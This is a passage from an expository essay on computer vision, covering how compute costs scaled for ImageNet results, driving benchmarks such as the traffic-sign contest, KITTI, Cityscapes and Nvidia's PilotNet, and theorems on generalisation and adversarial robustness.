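Published ImageNet results were much further from this limit than Thompson and colleagues had hoped. The arithmetic a network needed to process one image rose with roughly the ninth power of the improvement in top-1 error, so halving the error took about 512 times as much arithmetic. The capacity of the hardware used for training rose even faster, with about the fourteenth power. In a 2022 revision of their paper, they estimated a power of 12.5 for total training arithmetic. At that rate, halving the error takes more than 5,000 times as much arithmetic, with a range of about 1,500 to 17,500 times because of uncertainty in the fit.

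The best ImageNet error in 2020 was 11.5%. Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching 5% would take about 100,000 times as much computing and cost around $100 billion on the hardware of the time. This agrees with a fourteenth-power relationship, since (11.5 / 5)¹⁴ is about 116,000. The ninth power would have given only 1,800. They also fitted an exponential curve, which matched the existing results about equally well but implied a ten-trillion-fold increase, so the data give little guidance on the real cost. They did not expect anyone to spend this much, and offered the projections to show how much more efficient methods and chips would have to become.

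The projections hold methods fixed at their average level, although methods kept improving. When Thompson and colleagues added the year to their analysis, they found that three years of better methods improved results as much as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves about every 11 months, which is between the other two estimates.

By 2022 the best ImageNet network listed in their revised version, Google's CoCa, had an error of 9.0%. The lowest error had fallen by 2.5 points in two years, an improvement that would take about 30 times as much computing according to the curve behind the original projection. Progress on this test had become slow and expensive, as they predicted, but there is another possible explanation. Their curves assume that the error can fall to zero, but when a picture contains several objects, no amount of computing reliably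 predicts which one the labellers chose. If such pictures make up several of the remaining nine points, an error of 5% may be out of reach no matter how much is spent on computing.

Thompson and colleagues also expected computing costs to constrain deep learning more widely before long. This had not happened in language models by 2025. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of leading models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Better methods were part of the reason, but developers also kept buying more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing power used for notable models grew about fourfold every year.

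## What road-scene benchmarks and self-steering cars contributed

The needs of self-driving cars are a plausible motive for developing better vision methods. A car has to recognise signs, lanes and pedestrians in all kinds of light, and by 2017 carmakers and chip firms were spending heavily on the problem. Driving was one of the causes of the progress if those needs produced the new methods, but it was mainly a beneficiary if engineers took methods that researchers had developed for other purposes and put them into cars. Statistics on how much computing a better method saves can't settle this, because they don't show why somebody developed it.

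### The German traffic-sign contest

In a 2011 contest, a year before AlexNet, a group of convolutional networks beat people at recognising road signs. The organisers, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, report in *Man vs. Computer* (2012) that they cut 51,840 pictures of 43 kinds of sign from about ten hours of daytime video filmed on German roads. Each physical sign supplied 30 pictures as the car approached it, and the organisers kept all 30 in the same set so that the test would not contain near-copies of the training images.

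| Entrant | Correct on the 12,630 test images |
|---|---|
| Committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% |
| Best person | 99.22% |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% |
| Convolutional network by Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun | 98.31% |
| Random forest on hand-designed features | 96.14% |
| Linear classifier on hand-designed features | 95.68% |

The Swiss group behind DanNet won. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) report averaging the predictions of 25 networks, which took 37 hours to train on four graphics cards. They also write that people made twice as many errors as the networks. This is true of the average person, but the best person made about 99 mistakes and the networks 68, a gap that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

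People had to work from cropped pictures, some only 15 pixels wide. More than 70% of the best person's mistakes were on speed-limit signs, mostly because the digits were too small to read. This person made no mistakes on pictures larger than 45 pixels, but the networks still made some on the largest ones, which were often blurred. A single overexposed priority sign caused more than 15% of the networks' errors. The contest shows that networks were better at reading small, poor-quality pictures, which is only part of reading signs on the road, because a driver who can't read a distant sign usually gets a better look a second later.

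The contest's organisers had also located the signs in advance. Houben (2013) suggested that classifying signs might be considered a solved problem once a program has located them, and turned to the harder problem of locating them. The contest's leaderboard, run by the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, later listed a network with 99.71% accuracy, which left little to improve. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the winners, conceded in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that traffic signs are a highly restricted domain and that children are still much better at recognising patterns in general.

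The Swiss group achieved a striking result on road signs but did not develop its method around them. Cireşan and colleagues used the same kind of network for handwritten digits, Chinese characters and small photographs of everyday objects. On the Chinese characters, it reduced the error rate to 6.5%, from a previous best of 10.0%.

### Measuring distance on real streets

KITTI, a set of driving benchmarks from 2012, tested much more than recognition. Programs had to estimate distances from a pair of cameras, track each point from one frame to the next, reconstruct the path of the car carrying the cameras, and find other cars and pedestrians. To collect the data, Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun (*Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*) fitted a station wagon with four cameras, a laser scanner and a precise positioning system, and drove it around a mid-size city, through the countryside and on motorways.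 The laser and the positioning system supplied most of the right answers, and paid annotators drew more than 200,000 three-dimensional boxes around objects.

The distance task relies on the fact that a nearby object shifts more between two cameras than a distant one. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $b$ the distance between the cameras and $d$ the shift in pixels, the distance to the object is

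$$Z = \frac{f\,b}{d}.$$

KITTI's two cameras were 54 centimetres apart and had a focal length of roughly 700 pixels. A car 10 metres away therefore shifts by about 38 pixels between their images, and one 50 metres away by only 7.6. The benchmark counts a pixel as wrong if its estimated shift is off by more than three pixels. An error of exactly three pixels, which the benchmark accepts, would place the nearer car at 9.3 or 10.9 metres and the farther one at 36 or 83 metres. A program can thus score well on KITTI and still be badly wrong about distant traffic.

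In April 2012 the best method got 4.7% of the pixels wrong. Two methods that ranked high on Middlebury, a benchmark of laboratory photographs, got 20% and 34% wrong. They were good at tracing the outlines of well-textured objects, but streets contain reflections and large areas of bare road and wall. None of the methods that Geiger and colleagues tested was a neural network.

In August 2014 Jure Žbontar and Yann LeCun led the KITTI ranking with an error of 2.6%, using a convolutional network that judges whether two small patches from the left and right images show the same point. They trained it on KITTI itself, without ImageNet's labels, so a driving dataset supplied the training material for a real advance. The benchmark has only 194 training pairs, but with laser measurements for about half the pixels, these contain around 45 million examples.

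### From naming a picture to finding a pedestrian

An ImageNet network classifies a photograph as a whole, but a self-driving car must locate each pedestrian. In 2013 Ross Girshick and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, turned a network much like AlexNet into an object detector called R-CNN. A separate program first proposed about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object, mainly by grouping neighbouring areas of similar colour and texture. R-CNN then stretched each region to the network's input size, ran the network on it, and gave the resulting features to a simple classifier for each class. When several regions overlapped heavily, it kept only the one with the highest score.

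The leading hand-designed detector had a mean average precision of 33.7% on the PASCAL VOC images from 2007. It was a part-based detector, the same kind that Geiger and colleagues had tried on KITTI. R-CNN scored 44.7% with a network trained only on ImageNet, and 54.2% after further training on the PASCAL images. R-CNN therefore achieved more than half of the improvement before any of the network's filters were adjusted to the new task.

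Running a network 2,000 times per picture took 13 seconds on a graphics card, and a car at motorway speed travels about 400 metres in that time. Fast R-CNN (2015) ran the convolutional layers once over the whole picture and took each region's features from the result. Later that year, Faster R-CNN replaced the program that proposed regions with a small network that used the same features. It processed about five pictures a second, so a car at the same speed would travel about six metres per picture.

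Jonathan Long, Evan Shelhamer and Trevor Darrell, also at Berkeley, found a way to label every pixel. A fully connected layer that takes in a 7 by 7 grid does the same arithmetic as a set of filters seven units wide, so it can slide across a larger picture. Their fully convolutional network therefore produces a grid of class scores instead of a single set. For a street image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, the grid is 64 by 32, with one position for each 32 by 32 block of pixels. The network then enlarges this grid and adds scores from earlier layers, whose finer grids preserve the outlines of objects.

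R-CNN, its two faster successors and the pixel-labelling network all started from weights trained on ImageNet, largely because boxes and outlines take so much more work to produce than a single label per picture. For Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset from 2016, people spent more than an hour and a half on each finely labelled image, about 360 times the 15 seconds or so expected for a usable ImageNet photograph. In the COCO experiments described earlier, networks trained from scratch remained clearly worse than pretrained ones only when they had few training images. Cityscapes has 2,975 finely labelled training images, so it was probably in the range where pretraining matters most.

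### Cityscapes

In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) collected video from 50 cities, mostly in Germany. Several of the researchers worked for Daimler, which makes Mercedes cars. They had 5,000 images labelled finely, which took about 7,500 hours, and another 20,000 labelled coarsely, which took less than seven minutes per image. Every city belongs entirely to the training, validation or test set, so a network can't score well by memorising particular streets.

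The main score is intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number that belong to the class, the network assigned to it, or both:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

$TP$ is the number of pixels a network correctly assigns to the class, $FP$ is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and $FN$ is the number of the class's pixels it misses. If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels, 80 of them correctly, the score is 80 / (80 + 20 + 20), or about 67%. The benchmark averages this score over 19 classes.

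On the road-scene benchmark Cityscapes, giving each pixel position its most common training label, without looking at the picture, scores about 10%. Copying the labels of the most similar training image scores 21%. A fully convolutional network reached about 65% in 2016, and by the end of that year PSPNet, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the company SenseTime, reached 80.2%. PSPNet was built on a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, and its designers also tested it on indoor scenes and everyday photographs. Much of the fast rise on Cityscapes therefore came from progress made elsewhere.

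These percentages also tend to hide errors on small objects. Cordts and colleagues shrank the correct labels to one sixty-fourth of their width and height, enlarged them again and scored the result. These blocky labels scored about as well as the best networks of the time, because roads and buildings cover most of the picture. They therefore added a second score that gives small people and vehicles more weight. They left heavy rain and snow out of the benchmark because they thought those conditions needed special methods and datasets.

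Cityscapes became the most popular contest for labelling street scenes, with more than 100 entries according to *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019). It gave researchers a reason to work on sharp outlines and small objects, which matter little in ImageNet classification, where each image has a single label. Cordts and colleagues, who created Cityscapes, called large public datasets such as ImageNet a major reason for deep learning's success and complained that street-scene datasets were often much smaller.

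### From ALVINN to DAVE

Detecting objects and labeling pixels are intermediate steps, and a driving system still has to decide how to act on the results. End-to-end driving replaces those steps with one trained network that maps camera images to driving commands or a path. The idea is much older than AlexNet. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a fully connected network that steered a vehicle on public roads. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), NVIDIA's history of its own steering network, notes that ALVINN had only 30 units between input and output, and used low-resolution images and a coarse range finder.

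The DAVE project followed in 2003, with six months of funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. LeCun and several colleagues trained a convolutional network to steer a radio-controlled car 50 centimetres long, using pictures from two cameras and the steering commands of a person driving it. The car crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings and tended to drive towards the sun when it was low. The results still encouraged DARPA to start a four-year programme on learning for ground robots.

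DARPA's desert races of 2004 and 2005 and its city race of 2007 led to today's self-driving companies, but they owed little to deep learning. As far as Bojarski and colleagues know, machine learning played little or no part in the 2004 race, and only part of the winning software in 2005 used it. In 2007, laser scanners were crucial for avoiding obstacles.

### DAVE-2

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, applied the same idea to a full-size car at Nvidia. Their network, DAVE-2, had five convolutional and three fully connected layers with 250,000 weights, about 1/240 as many as AlexNet. People drove for about 72 hours while three cameras behind the windscreen recorded the road and a computer recorded the steering. The network learned to predict $1/r$, where $r$ is the radius of the turn in metres. This value is 0.02 for a bend with a 50-metre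 radius and zero for a straight road, where $r$ itself would be infinite. Training minimised the average squared difference between the network's value and the driver's.

A system that learns to steer by copying good drivers sees few examples of how to recover from a mistake. A car pointing one degree off the direction of its lane at 20 metres a second drifts a metre sideways in about three seconds. The camera then shows a view that is rare in the training data, so the next steering command is likely to be worse, and the errors build up.

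The outer cameras helped solve this problem, because each records what the central camera would see if the car were too far to one side. The team paired each of these pictures with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. They simulated further shifts and rotations by distorting the images as if the ground were flat and everything above the horizon were infinitely far away. (Pomerleau had already trained ALVINN on shifted images.) After training, the car needed only the central camera.

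In an early trial, the team trained the network only on shifted images and put it on a small wheeled robot, which followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. They suspected that the network had never learned to correct its direction. Once they added rotated images, the robot stayed on the path.

Bojarski and colleagues explain in their 2020 history that poles and trees lean in the distorted images, and that the lean reveals how far an image has been shifted. A network could therefore learn to work out the right correction from the leaning poles instead of the road. This would work in training and in a simulator built with the same distortions, but not in a car. To make the lean harder to exploit, they mixed images from cameras in different positions.

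Before road tests, the team measured the network in a simulator that replayed about three hours of recorded driving and shifted the pictures according to the network's steering. Whenever the simulated car was more than a metre from the centre of its lane, the program put it back and counted one intervention. With $n$ interventions in $T$ seconds, and six seconds allowed for each,

$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{6n}{T}\right) \times 100\%.$$

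On the road, Bojarski and colleagues reported that the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive between two towns in New Jersey. They did not give the number of interventions on that drive, but by the simulator's formula, 98% means one every five minutes. The figure leaves out lane changes and turns from one road to another, and the car's ordinary cruise control managed its speed. The car also covered 10 miles of motorway without an intervention.

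This was a demonstration by the company that sold the car's computer, on roads near its office, and most of the training data came from the same part of New Jersey. It is good evidence that steering commands alone can teach a network to follow a road. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) identified the parts of the picture that most influenced the steering, such as lane markings, parked cars and the grass verge. Shifting only those parts changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole picture. Bojarski and colleagues also wrote that driving without human intervention would require major improvements.

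Preparations for a public show in Las Vegas in January 2017 exposed one of the weaknesses. The team had prepared the network, by then called PilotNet, on the demonstration course during unusually rainy weather. The network drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane after workers changed the fences and banners around the course. Retraining with new recordings fixed both problems in time for the show.

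Early versions of the network drove about 10 km between interventions on a New Jersey motorway. By 2020 the distance on motorways had risen to about 500 km. The network then had a modified ResNet design and trained on millions of frames from a fleet of recording cars. It also learned from lane centres that people had marked by hand, because imitating drivers' actual paths, combined with the artificial shifts, had led to poor driving on the road. The 50-fold improvement therefore came from more data, more computing, better methods and more human labelling than the original idea had called for.

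### Did driving cause the progress?

The strongest evidence that driving research helped deep learning comes from before the boom. DARPA's robot projects funded work on learned steering when convolutional networks were, in the words of Bojarski and colleagues, a "shunned technology". KITTI then gave researchers laser measurements they could hardly have collected in a laboratory, and Cityscapes rewarded accurate outlines. Driving also made speed important. In 2015, Joseph Redmon and colleagues introduced YOLO, a detector that processed 45 pictures a second, and mentioned driving cars without special sensors among its possible uses. But YOLO too was pretrained on ImageNet, and its main tests used everyday photographs.

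The most important methods came from outside driving research. LeCun developed his convolutional networks to read handwriting. Dropout was first tested on digits, and batch normalisation and residual connections became known through ImageNet results. PilotNet used the ResNet design after ResNet had succeeded in image classification, and I have found no ImageNet winner that used a design from a driving system.

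The evidence for that last point is weak because it comes from the few winners described earlier rather than a systematic search of the contest entries.

The timing of the money also suggests that, up to 2017, driving mainly benefited from progress in deep learning, though it made real contributions to a few tasks such as measuring distance. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on graphics cards made for video games, and Nvidia had released CUDA in 2007. In the financial year that ended in January 2017, Nvidia earned $487 million from the car industry, about 7% of its revenue, and $4.06 billion from gaming. Intel agreed to buy Mobileye, a maker of driving cameras, for about $15 billion in March 2017, after most of the fall in ImageNet error. Hopes of a future car market may have influenced chip designers before the sales arrived, and company accounts can't rule that out. But in 2016, Nvidia's own engineers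 attributed the spread of convolutional networks to graphics processors and large labelled datasets, citing the ImageNet contest as their example.

### End-to-end driving in 2025 and 2026

Recent end-to-end driving systems build on language models, much as earlier ones built on image classification. A vision-language-action model starts from a network trained on large collections of pictures and text, then learns to produce a driving path as well as words. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (2026) cites many such designs, and *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) adds a language-based memory.

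The released version of Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) has about ten billion weights, 40,000 times as many as DAVE-2. It writes a short explanation along with its planned path. Nvidia reported that this made planning up to 12% more accurate in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path, and that the system responded within a tenth of a second in a test car. These are Nvidia's own results, and accuracy on recorded scenes does not measure how often a car would need help.

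Independent researchers have questioned whether these explanations reflect what the cameras show. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues asked 12 vision-language models questions about road scenes. The models often gave plausible answers even when the images were badly degraded or missing, apparently by relying on general knowledge and hints in the questions. A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence that a system has seen the road correctly, though the study didn't test how safely a car would drive.

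Investors are still funding self-driving cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced a $16 billion funding round in February 2026. Tesla, which also describes its driving software as end-to-end, sold it in 2025 as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and still required drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over.

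## What mathematics proves about generalisation and robustness

Unlike a road demonstration, which covers only the roads driven, a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions. Its value for a car's camera therefore depends on whether real photographs meet those assumptions. The theorems below concern how well a network does on new images and how much an attacker can change an image before the network's answer changes.

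### The classical expectation

AlexNet had about 50 weights for every training photograph. A model with more weights than examples can usually fit any set of training labels, just as a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten points. Classical theory therefore predicted that such a model would memorise its examples and fail on new ones.

The usual way to express this is a capacity bound. Take a set $H$ of classifiers that answer +1 or −1, and $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the set satisfies

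$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + R_n(H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term is small: under 2 percentage points for 50,000 examples and 95% confidence. The middle term, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the set can fit random labels:

$$R_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, h(x_i)\right].$$

A coin flip sets each label $s_i$ to +1 or −1, and the classifier that best agrees with those labels gives the maximum. If the set of classifiers contains only one rule and its opposite, the complexity for 100 examples is about 0.08. If the set can reproduce any labels, the complexity is 1, and the bound allows an error above 100%. Such bounds gave strong guarantees for simpler models like support vector machines, according to *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026).

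### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether real networks can do this. They gave every training image a random label and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. The results below are for two versions of Google's Inception network, without dropout, random cropping or other explicit protections against overfitting:

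| Training images | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.2% | 0.1% |

With random labels there is nothing to learn, so accuracy on test images was no better than guessing. Yet training took only slightly longer. The networks even fitted images made of random pixels. When only some of the labels were random, they still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so the networks learned the real pattern and memorised the exceptions. (A small AlexNet with a penalty on large weights did fail to fit random labels.)

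The Rademacher complexity depends on the network's design and the images, but not on their labels, so both CIFAR-10 networks in the table have the same bound. The network trained on random labels had a 90-point gap between training and test accuracy, so any valid bound must be at least that large. The same bound can't predict the gap of only 14 points for the network trained on true labels, so capacity bounds are valid but uninformative for these networks.

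Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labels for $n$ different images of $d$ numbers each. The first layer reduces each image to a single number, which puts the images in order. Each rectified unit switches on just before one image and stays on for all later ones, so its output weight can be set to fit that image's label without changing the network's output for earlier images. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 weights, while the network in the table had 1.65 million.

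Explicit protections against overfitting don't explain the difference either. The ImageNet network reached 77.8% accuracy on test images with all of them, 73.0% with random image changes alone, and 59.8% with none. The protections help a lot, but guessing would give 0.1%, so most of the ability to generalise must come from somewhere else.

### Implicit bias, double descent and compression

One reply is that gradient descent is biased toward certain solutions among those that fit. Suppose a linear model has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and the correct output 5. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fits perfectly, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the inputs to the weights, so training that starts from zero can only move along the direction (1, 2). It stops at (1, 2), the smallest solution, which has a length of about 2.2, compared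 with 5 for (5, 0). This tendency, which nobody programmed, is called implicit bias.

Zhang and colleagues found that smallest-norm solutions, applied to similarities between images, misclassified only 1.2% of handwritten test digits despite fitting every training label. But the norm alone doesn't predict accuracy, since a preprocessing step raised it from 220 to 390 while halving the error to 0.6%. The full title of *Deep lifts* (2026) claims that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer". If that is right, the network's design must account for much of its ability to generalise.

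*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) showed that as a model grows, its error on new data can fall, rise, and then fall again once the model is larger than it needs to be to fit the training data exactly. This pattern, which the paper called double descent, challenged the textbook overfitting curve, in which error falls and then only rises. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from as early as 1989.

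Linear regression shows why. Take 100 examples with independent, normally distributed inputs, and labels that contain random errors with a variance of 1. If the model has $p$ weights and training finds the smallest solution, the expected squared error that comes from fitting those random errors is $p/(99-p)$ for fewer than 99 weights and $100/(p-101)$ for more than 101:

| Weights | Error from fitting noise |
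|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With about 100 weights, there is essentially one way to fit all the data, and it often needs huge weights. With 1,000, there are many ways, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over all of them. The table leaves out a second source of error, the part of the true pattern that the model misses. This error can grow as the number of inputs increases and the number of examples stays the same, so larger models are not always better.

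A third line of work replaces the capacity of all possible networks with a property of the one that training produced. Suppose a computer can write down the trained network in $b$ bits, using a code chosen before anyone saw the training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between its training error and its error on new data is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

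AlexNet's weights take about 1.9 billion bits at 32 bits each, which gives a bound of about 2,300 percentage points on the gap between training and test error. This is useless because the gap cannot exceed 100 points. The bound would guarantee a gap below 50 points only if the network were compressed to about 115 kilobytes.

This approach avoids the problem that random labels cause for capacity bounds. A random choice among 1,000 classes contains about 10 bits of information, so a network that reproduced random labels for all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs would have to store nearly 13 million bits. It couldn't be compressed below that size, so it would get no guarantee. A network that learned a real pattern might compress further. In 2018 Wenda Zhou and colleagues used compression to prove a bound for a network trained on ImageNet, but it guaranteed little more than that the network did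 better than guessing.

### What is settled

By 2026 mathematicians had proved that a model can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains the conditions for this in linear regression, which concern how the variation in the data is spread over different directions. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a broader theory. It describes earlier proofs of harmless overfitting as mainly limited to linear models and closely related ones, and capacity bounds as vacuous at practical scale.

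The number of weights alone is therefore a poor reason to expect failure. No generally accepted theorem predicts how accurate a deep network will be on new photographs from its design and training photographs, so researchers still have to measure accuracy on test images.

### Robust learning can need more examples

An attacker looks for the worst small change to an image. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that resisting such changes can take far more training data than doing well on ordinary test images, which nobody chose to cause errors.

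In their first model, an "image" is a list of $d$ numbers. Each image in one class is a hidden pattern $\theta$ plus random noise, and each image in the other is $-\theta$ plus random noise. The pattern's numbers have a typical size of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$. The noise is much larger than the pattern in any single number, but a classifier can combine all $d$ of them.

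A simple learner multiplies each training image by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results to get a list of weights. It then classifies a new image by the sign of the weighted sum. With suitable constants, a single training image is enough for 99% accuracy, because the sum typically has the correct sign and a size of about $d$, the number of values in an image. After one training image the weights are mostly noise, with a typical size of $d^{1/4}$, so an attacker who can change every value in the new image by up to $\varepsilon$ can shift the sum by about $\varepsilon\, d^{5/4}$. This shift is larger than $d$ when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $d^{-1/4}$, or about 0.05 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

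Averaging $n$ training images shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the learner needs roughly

$$n \approx \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

images to withstand the attack. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better: apart from constants, any method needs at least $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, an image with four times as many pixels takes about twice as many examples.

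Photographs aren't random clouds around two fixed patterns, and the amount of training data needed depends heavily on such differences. In a second model from the same paper, every number is either +1 or −1, so a classifier can undo the attacker's change by rounding each number to the nearer value, and one training image is again enough. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of training digits needed in practice.

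No such simple fix exists for colour photographs. A network trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on its training images. This drop is consistent with a shortage of data but doesn't prove one. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models, so collecting more images may not be enough.

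### Accuracy and robustness can conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the conflict between robustness and accuracy remains even with unlimited data. The example has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature equals $y$ with 95% probability and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is a random number with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

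Take $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03. A single weak feature is almost worthless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is nearly always right. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that mean to $-0.03y$ and makes the sign nearly always wrong. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1:

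| The classifier uses | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

No cleverer classifier can have both advantages. In 5% of ordinary cases the strong feature is wrong, and a classifier with 99% accuracy has to side with the weak features in at least four fifths of them. Under attack, the other 95% of cases look exactly the same: the strong feature gives one answer and the weak features the opposite. The classifier sides with the weak features there too, so it is right in at most a fifth of these cases, or 19% of all cases. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$,

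$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p$ = 0.95, an ordinary accuracy of 96% allows a robust accuracy of at most 76%.

The example assumes that a permitted change can make one class look like the other even to someone who knows exactly how the data were generated. This is doubtful for photographs, because people reliably recognise cars and pedestrians, and a change too small to notice doesn't turn one into the other. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on real images. They argue that networks may still get part of their accuracy from weak, fragile features, and would lose that part if training forced them to ignore those features. The theorem may therefore explain why many robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images, but it doesn't rule out a better design.

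### Smooth fitting takes more weights

A network is easier to attack if a tiny change in the image can produce a large change in its scores. The Lipschitz constant $L$ measures the worst case. If two images are a distance $r$ apart, their scores differ by at most $Lr$, so a function with a small $L$ is smooth. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values.

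Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small model can't fit noisy data smoothly. Leaving out smaller factors, a model with $p$ weights that fits $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each must have

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ weights are enough for plain fitting, but keeping $L$ constant as the problem grows takes about $nd$.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The model's output must vary smoothly with its weights, and the weights can't be astronomically large. The labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit the training labels more closely than the true pattern alone would allow. The images must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them, as it does on random points on a high-dimensional sphere.

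The last assumption is central to the proof. A smooth function that is almost constant is unlikely to match a mixture of random labels. For one fixed function, the probability of fitting all $n$ is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ weights can produce roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging this gives the theorem.

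Bubeck and Sellke speculate that robust networks for ImageNet may need 10 to 100 billion weights, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. Their calculation replaces the number of pixels with a much smaller "effective dimension", because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. They guess that this dimension is about a hundredth of the pixel count, but also cite an estimate of around 40. With 14 million images, an effective dimension of 40 would lower the requirement to roughly 0.6 billion weights, a size that already existed.

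Real photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry either. For general data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that a number of weights proportional to $n$ may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended the law from the squared error of the original proof to common classification losses. But $L$ is a worst case over all possible inputs, including ones that look nothing like photographs, and the theorem doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. A large network can also have a huge $L$, so size doesn't guarantee robustness.

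### Guarantees for a single network

These theorems describe what learning can achieve in general. An engineer usually has the narrower question of whether any change smaller than a given radius can alter a particular network's answer for a particular image. Formal verification is an attempt to answer this by treating the network as a system of equations. A complete verifier either proves that no such change exists or finds one.

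Each rectified unit is either on or off, so 100 units that could be in either state have about 10³⁰ combinations. Verifiers can rule out many of these at once, but verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that complete verification methods had not by then got beyond networks with about 100,000 unit outputs. A single layer of a realistic network can have 3.2 million.

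Faster verifiers track only the range that each value can take. Suppose two units always output the same number as each other, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always zero, but a verifier that calculates it from the ranges alone gets anything from −0.2 to 0.2. These overestimates build up through the layers, so the verifier may fail to certify a network that is robust.

Another approach is to build networks with a known Lipschitz constant. For Euclidean changes, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified radius as

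$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

If a network gives "car" a score of 2 and "pedestrian" a score of 1, and its Lipschitz constant $L$ is 1, no change to the input smaller than 0.71 can alter the answer. If $L$ is 1,000, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.0007. Designers keep $L$ at 1 by making sure that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. This is harder for transformers, because the standard step that compares patches has no finite Lipschitz constant.

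Randomised smoothing works with any network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. If $p_A$ is the probability of that answer, $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

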